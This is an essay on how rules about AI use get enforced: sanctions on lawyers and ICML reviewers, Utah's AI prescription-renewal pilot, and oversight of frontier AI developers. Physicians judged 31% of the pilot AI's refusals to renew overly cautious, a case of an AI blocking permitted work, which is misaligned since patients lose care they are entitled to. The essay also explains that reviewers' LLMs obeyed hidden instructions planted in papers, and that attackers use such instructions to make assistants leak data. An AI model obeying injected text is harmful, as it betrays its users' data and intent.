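The internal rules may also have led to penalties that nobody published. Employers rarely announce that they reprimanded a clerk or a parish secretary, while court sanctions are public by default. Breaches are probably not rare. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a study of 48,340 respondents in which about half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. The lack of known penalties in these rows is therefore weak evidence that employers never impose them, and even weaker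 evidence that employees comply.

The age of the rules matters too. Rule 11 is decades old, while the Biloxi policy took effect in January 2026 and the California courts had until December 2025 to adopt theirs. Some of the empty cells in the last column may be filled later.

The eleven rows are also far from independent. Colorado's conduct rules and Rule 11 often apply to the same lawyers and the same false citations, and opposing lawyers find the errors under both. One group of organisers ran both ICML policies, and one council wrote both California texts. ICML's reviewers and arXiv's computer scientists belong largely to the same research community. So the four rules with penalties come from only two settings, American litigation and computing research. Finally, the scores were assigned with the penalties already known, which makes it easy to see a clear trace wherever somebody was caught.

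### Published scorings of AI policies

Other researchers have scored AI policies for enforceability, which offers a partial check. *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing* (Giusti, Filetti and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 60 leading cancer journals in early 2025. Two investigators coded each policy separately and agreed on 96.7% of their initial codes. Of the 60 journals, 58 required authors to disclose AI use, but only 21 (35%) specified any consequence for breaking the policy, such as rejection or retraction.

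Eight of 20 Springer Nature journals named consequences, compared with three of 17 from Elsevier and none of six from Wiley. Giusti and colleagues report that the differences between publishers were statistically significant (p = 0.048). This result is fragile because several publishers, including one with a single journal, had too few journals for the test to be reliable.

The 35% is close to the 30% of AI soft-law programmes that Brookings reported as mentioning enforcement or implementation, though Giusti and colleagues counted only consequences for violations, a stricter test than the soft-law survey's. Even so, both found that most policies only state what people should do. In peer review, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) finds that conferences mostly trust reviewers to certify their own compliance, and that current detectors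 cannot reliably tell permitted polishing from forbidden use.

Studies of national policies disagree about how much legal force should count. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a country can earn up to 22 points for its policy on a given topic, including 16 for its frameworks, but a binding framework earns only one point more than a similar non-binding one. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, treat legal force, monitoring and penalties as parts of enforceability, and score each item against the provision that supports it. They say their method covers what policies provide on paper and does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

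These studies broadly agree about policy texts, but none of them tests the table's last column. Scoring AI policies by their text could even rank them in the wrong order. New Mexico's medical policy would score well because it states an explicit duty and lists penalties up to loss of licence. A search for AI policies would miss Rule 11, which doesn't mention AI, although it has led to far more penalties than New Mexico's policy.

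Marchant reports that soft law in his survey worked better when indirect enforcement was credible and the programme was seen as legitimate. The seven features do not include legitimacy. ICML's reviewers had agreed to their policy, which may partly explain why some of those caught breaking it wrote in to accept responsibility. More than a fifth of the surveyed Policy A reviewers used an LLM despite that agreement.

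### What a better comparison would need

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for finding patterns in a small set of cases. The researcher scores each case on several conditions and on an outcome, here whether anyone imposed a penalty, and groups the cases by their combination of conditions in a "truth table". The researcher then looks for combinations that always go with the outcome and removes conditions that make no difference. Unlike a regression, which usually estimates the separate effect of each factor, QCA allows several combinations to lead to the same result. Non-enforcement is analyzed separately, because the reasons one rule is not enforced need not be the reverse of the reasons another is.

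*QCA for Field Research* (2025) recommends the method for 10 to 50 cases, which is too many to keep in one's head and too few for most conventional statistics. Eleven rules would just qualify, but seven conditions are too many for them. Training slides from Be-cause Health (2016), a Belgian health network, advise having at least three times as many cases as conditions, and preferably 2 to the power of the number of conditions. For seven features, this means

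3 × 7 = 21 cases at least, and preferably 2⁷ = 128

With three features, the standard calls for at least nine cases, and there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations to fill. Eleven rules nominally meet that standard, but they fill just five of the eight combinations if only a "yes" counts as having a feature. One of the five is contradictory because both ICML policies have someone who looks and control over the offender, but no clear trace, and only one led to penalties. None of the rules combines a clear trace and someone who looks with a lack of control over the offender. The withdrawn federal rulings come closest and would be a sensible case to add.

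A serious study would need perhaps 30 rules from unrelated bodies in several countries, each scored on one specified breach. The people scoring the features should not know which rules had led to penalties. Disciplinary offices, publishers and employers would have to share anonymised records, or the study would again mistake unpublished penalties for an absence of penalties. It should also record each rule's age and whether the rule covers outsiders or the body's own staff, since either factor could produce the pattern in the table.

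New rules allow an easier test, because researchers can score them before any penalties exist. The Tenth Circuit's human-check rule, which takes effect in January 2027, is a good candidate. If the three features matter, the court will penalise lawyers for false citations but will almost never penalise them for skipping the check when the brief turns out to be correct.

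## What this implies for governing frontier AI

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who could lose a licence, a job or a paper. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also creates problems that involve no such person. An AI can do a profession's work without a licensed human checking each result, and the companies that build the models make decisions that no bar authority or medical board oversees. Professional bodies have decades of practice in disciplining their members, but very little in dealing with software and almost none in dealing with AI developers. Their record is therefore a weaker guide to governing software, and weaker still to governing developers.

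### Professionals who use better models

Nearly every known penalty for misusing AI began with a visible error. Better models make fewer of these errors, so enforcement might weaken just as professionals hand more of their work to AI.

Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs a year and leave half of them unchecked. If 4% of the unchecked briefs contain a fake case, and judges write a decision about one in six of those, the courts issue

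50,000 × 0.04 / 6 ≈ 333 decisions a year

If AI use then doubles and the error rate falls to 0.4%, the number of penalties drops to about 67. Twice as many briefs go unchecked, but a lawyer who checks nothing is penalized for one brief in 1,500 instead of one in 150.

Courts would receive 400 briefs with fake cases instead of 2,000, which would be a good result if fake cases were the only harm. But an unchecked brief that cites no fake cases can still miss the decision that would have won, and the client may never find out. The fear of citing a fake case probably makes some lawyers read their drafts more carefully, and that fear would weaken as fake cases became rarer.

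There is no sign of this decline yet. Charlotin's database gained about five cases a day through most of 2026, while the models improved a great deal. The best-known test of professional legal research tools dates from 2025, and there seems to be no comparable public test of the versions lawyers were using in late 2026. Court decisions can't fill the gap because most don't name the tool, and a fake case filed in October may have come from an old, free chatbot.

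Better models are a greater threat to rules that require a person to do the work, such as ICML's ban on LLMs in reviews or the pope's request about homilies. ICML caught reviewers because their LLMs followed an instruction, hidden in the paper, to include certain phrases in the review. Attackers also use hidden instructions, for example to make an AI assistant leak data, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore them. A model that ignores them will also leave out ICML's phrases.

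Agentic AI could make enforcement easier because an agent that searches, drafts and sends documents can log each step. A lawyer who asks a chatbot a question on a phone leaves no record that a tribunal would know to request. With agent logs, a court that found one false citation could ask for the log, and could easily establish whether a lawyer had let an agent file documents on its own, against California's advice. Courts would first have to require lawyers to keep these logs.

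As AI tools improve, tribunals may also penalise professionals for ignoring a good one. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice claim against a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had spotted the bleeding. Among participants who learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, 48.8% did. A disciplinary tribunal might reason in the same way, and physicians would then need to know how reliable each tool is, which is often hard for them to judge.

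### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah has gone unusually far in letting AI do a licensed profession's work. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, which sets aside specific rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient who wants the AI to renew a prescription confirms she lives in Utah, picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays the company Doctronic $4. The AI may not start a prescription, change a dose or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

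The pilot has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the renewal directly and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The second phase may involve less review than this, because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases at that stage.

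The pilot went live in January 2026. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because a physician has to recheck the dose, side effects and new drug interactions. It added that patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for years, and recommended suspending the programme immediately.

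The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) and the AI office (OAIP) replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that it already met the standard of care because it was still in phase one, with a physician reviewing every refill. They invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals, but reminded the board that it "serves in an advisory capacity". In a footnote, they added that letters of this kind should come only out of public meetings.

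### Who held the power to stop it

Critics often describe the dispute as between doctors and a technology office. *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, by the consumer group Public Citizen and ten other organisations, says that state bodies with technology expertise but no licensing authority should defer to licensing boards on medical practice.

But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot approve a pilot alone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses physicians in Utah and whose director also signed the refusal to suspend the pilot. The division therefore had the power to block the pilot but chose to approve it, and the practitioners who advise the division later objected. The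 case is weak evidence that licensing authorities lack power over AI, but it shows more clearly that clinical expertise and legal power can belong to different bodies.

A medical board with its own statutory powers might have accused Doctronic of practising medicine without a licence. The accusation would probably fail in a state like Utah, where the legislature has authorised officials to waive the licensing rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

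Professional discipline still applies to the pilot in one respect, because each prescription goes out under the name and licence of a physician the company employs. Courts have fined lawyers for signing filings they had not read. But a tribunal would find it harder to call a physician careless for not reading each renewal, because the state had agreed to a system in which nobody reads most of them.

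The AI office has more control over Doctronic than a medical board usually has over a physician. It receives monthly reports, has a legal duty to audit the company, publishes the agreement and can end it at any time for any reason. Its weakness is its limited independence. Its stated objectives include both protecting the public and fostering innovation, so it has reasons to want the experiment it is judging to succeed. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the five-member board overseeing the pilot consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

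### What the pilot's results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors, which is probably this figure. It overstates agreement because only cases of disagreement got a second review, which could only raise the rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

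The AI seems cautious. Physicians judged 31% of its refusals to renew overly cautious, and the company can adjust the system to approve more. The status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents in about three months, but outside testers found potential weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system.

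The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show safety. The size of the sample supports this. Under the revised agreement, the AI can leave phase one for a group of medicines after 250 renewals in that group, if the office approves. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases is

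(1 − p)²⁵⁰

If about 1.2% of renewals, or one in 83, contained a serious error, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 250 cases. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would produce 1,200 serious errors. A further 1,000 cases without a serious error would lower the 95% upper limit on the error rate to about 0.24%.

The pilot is also smaller than the controversy suggests. It drew 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data that Doctronic gave the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it by then.

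The board gained some influence from its protest. It now has an AI working group that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals but has no veto. The office also tightened the pilot by changing the threshold of 250 renewals, which originally applied to all medicines together, and by removing two drugs from the list. Meanwhile, it has approved further pilots, including one in which an AI diagnoses acne and chooses a topical treatment. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that three of the new pilots could eventually run without human review.

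### Responses from medical organisations and their critics

The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup on 19 May 2026, a month after the state's refusal. It asked the workgroup to examine regulatory sandboxes and draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, particularly on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no physician supervision. Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that by December the federation was calling for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses or renews prescriptions, and for standards like those that apply to physicians.

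These recommendations take effect only where boards adopt them. In a state like Utah, adoption by the board would change little unless the licensing division or the legislature agreed. In 2024 the federation had advised boards to review how their state defines the practice of medicine so that they could oversee providers "human or otherwise", according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra. Changing that definition usually requires a statute.

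Public Citizen and its co-signers asked the federation to go further and urge boards to oppose AI renewal systems until their legality and safety have been reviewed. Their most practical proposal is that every AI-assisted clinical interaction should leave a record of what information the system used, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. Doctors' own use of AI rarely leaves such a record, and boards could require one without deciding whether AI may prescribe.

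The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. In October 2026 it also published a framework under which agentic AI can be given clinical authority only on the basis of evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. The AMA also opposes making physicians fully responsible for an AI tool's errors, so the developer or the hospital would have to take responsibility for many of them.

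Others want to license the software itself. A 2025 article in JAMA Internal Medicine, summarised in Dattani's *From Software to Practitioner* (2025), proposed a licensing framework for AI like the one for clinicians, arguing that existing rules for medical devices fit general-purpose models badly. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model bill from ALEC, an American association of state legislators, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider with its own advisory board. A regulator could withdraw a licence, but that would not deter the software, so the penalty would have to hurt the company, which could release a new version under a new name.

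Supporters of clinical AI also distrust the existing boards. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), another model bill, would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what clinical AI may do, to prevent "turf wars". The suspicion is reasonable, since physicians have an economic interest in keeping prescriptions to themselves. But a supermajority rule would be a poor remedy because it would make well-founded restrictions as hard to adopt as self-interested ones.

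### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office and a state legislator posted draft legislation for the 2027 session that would divide clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. Directive systems act under an approved protocol before a provider reviews the action. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement, as Doctronic does.

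The definition of "meaningful review" is the most useful part of the draft for enforcement. A licensed provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to reject it. Checking only a sample does not count, nor does checking afterwards or review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. In April the state had assured the board that random sampling would provide "continued clinical oversight" in phase three, but under the draft that sampling would not count as meaningful review.

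*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) places the boundary in nearly the same spot. It proposes five levels of clinical autonomy, and at the fourth the system starts acting without a human authorising each case. Doctronic would cross that boundary when it moves from phase one to phase two.

The draft would treat whoever controls an AI system that acts before review as a healthcare provider whom patients can sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no sandbox agreement could waive this liability. Patients' lawyers would have a motive to look for errors, as opposing lawyers do with citations, so Utah would not need inspectors to find each breach. The lawyers would still need to discover that an AI had acted. The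 office describes the text as "not set in stone".

### Promises that AI companies make

AI developers also write rules for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. The company interprets the policy itself and can change it. This resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, in which each firm graded its own progress, except that Anthropic has given an outsider some access.

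That outsider is METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 METR estimated, using internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have prompted this, but the timing alone does not establish it.

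Few professional bodies have learned as much as METR about a breach that leaves no public trace. But METR depends on the developer for access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also cannot penalise anyone. Of the seven features, it provides some visibility and someone who looks, but no control over anything the developer needs.

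The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker still. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The table scores these commitments in the same way as the eleven professional rules. "Partly" again covers features on which there is little public evidence. The table also includes two legal comparisons. The first is Utah's HB286, which, according to KSL's *The trust factor*, would have required frontier developers to publish child protection plans and protect whistleblowers, with civil penalties of up to $3 million. The second is American securities law, which lets investors and regulators act against false statements about important facts.

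| Commitment and breach | Binding duty | Precise act | Visible trace | Motive to look | Control | Independent decision | Money and staff | Known penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own policy: understating a risk | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | None found |
| Paris Call: not sharing an alert about an incident | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | None found |
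| Utah HB286: not publishing a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Never became law |
| Securities law: misleading investors about a risk | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known over AI safety |

The companies' promises score worst on binding duty and control, the two features that voluntary associations also tend to lack. HB286 would have imposed a binding duty and, through fines, some control, but it did not pass. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes this to White House opposition in its headline. Even if the bill had passed, a missing plan would have been the easiest breach to detect, and a bad plan would have been much harder to penalise.

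Securities law looks promising. Its ban on misleading investors, like a lawyer's duty of honesty to a court, is general and older than AI, and investors who lose money have a strong reason to look for false statements. It also covers private companies that sell shares. But its purpose is to protect investors, not the public. A company that accurately told investors its work endangered the public, and then went ahead, would not have misled them.

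### Licensing developers or auditors

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Every developer of such models would need a licence, so the regulator could set conditions before a release instead of waiting for harm. Penalties after the event work tolerably well for lawyers who cite fake cases, because this happens often and courts can usually repair the damage. They are less suited to dangerous AI models, because a single misuse could do irreparable damage.

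A licensing system alone may not do much to enforce rules on AI. Medical boards have licensed physicians for generations, yet no American board is known to have disciplined one over AI, because breaches rarely come to the boards' attention. A regulator might also hesitate to revoke a developer's licence, its main penalty, because thousands of businesses may depend on that company's models, whereas a physician's patients can find another doctor. Following Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the regulator could also have smaller penalties, such as fines, compulsory outside testing or a delay to one release.

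Licensing would also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Altman's rivals could fairly be suspicious of his proposal, since his company is one of the largest. One country's licensing rules would have little effect on a foreign company that publishes a model for anyone to download.

Licensing the auditors would address the lack of visibility more directly, and accounting offers a precedent. A listed company needs audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign has leverage. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline audit firms. An AI evaluator would have the control that METR lacks if it had a legal right to internal data and developers needed its approval before release.

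The same precedent shows the main danger. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and Enron's auditor had approved its accounts. Methods for evaluating AI are also less settled than those of accounting. METR reported in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A licence based on today's tests could exclude small evaluators with better ideas and make results seem more precise than they are. It probably makes sense to guarantee evaluators access first and license them once they agree on what a competent evaluation contains.

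Companies are meanwhile arguing for less. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A court's independence is valuable, but the government would need strong evidence early, and the developer would hold most of it.

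A smaller step would copy Federal Rule 11, the signing rule that has worked best against lawyers. Since 2002 the chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports personally. A law could require a named executive to sign each risk report after a reasonable inquiry. If an evaluator or an employee then exposed a hidden risk, a court would have somebody to penalise, though the signature itself would not reveal the risk.

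### Whether only states can do this

Many people conclude that professional bodies are irrelevant and that only states can govern frontier AI. The Utah pilot supports this view with respect to power, because a state agreement prevailed over the objections of most of a medical board. States can also compel a company to hand over data, which METR cannot do.

States' record of using this power is less encouraging. Utah's legislature considered but did not enact binding duties for frontier developers, while the state's AI office approved more clinical pilots. Other states may follow, since Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona and its chief executive says Texas and Wyoming have similar relief programmes. A state can also give a regulator powers without the staff to use them, as Georgia did. A state that wants to attract AI companies has much the same conflict of interest as a trade association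 that polices its members.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) puts more weight on reforming institutions in general. It argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' capabilities, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence. The record of professionals' use of AI largely supports this view. Courts handle fabricated citations fairly well under old rules because opposing lawyers already check each other's work, and medical boards might do better with more investigators and compulsory records than with another AI policy.

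The argument is less convincing for the companies that build the models. A better-run court or hospital can catch more of the errors that AI makes there, but it cannot see what happens inside a developer before a release. That would require someone with a legal right to inspect the developer.
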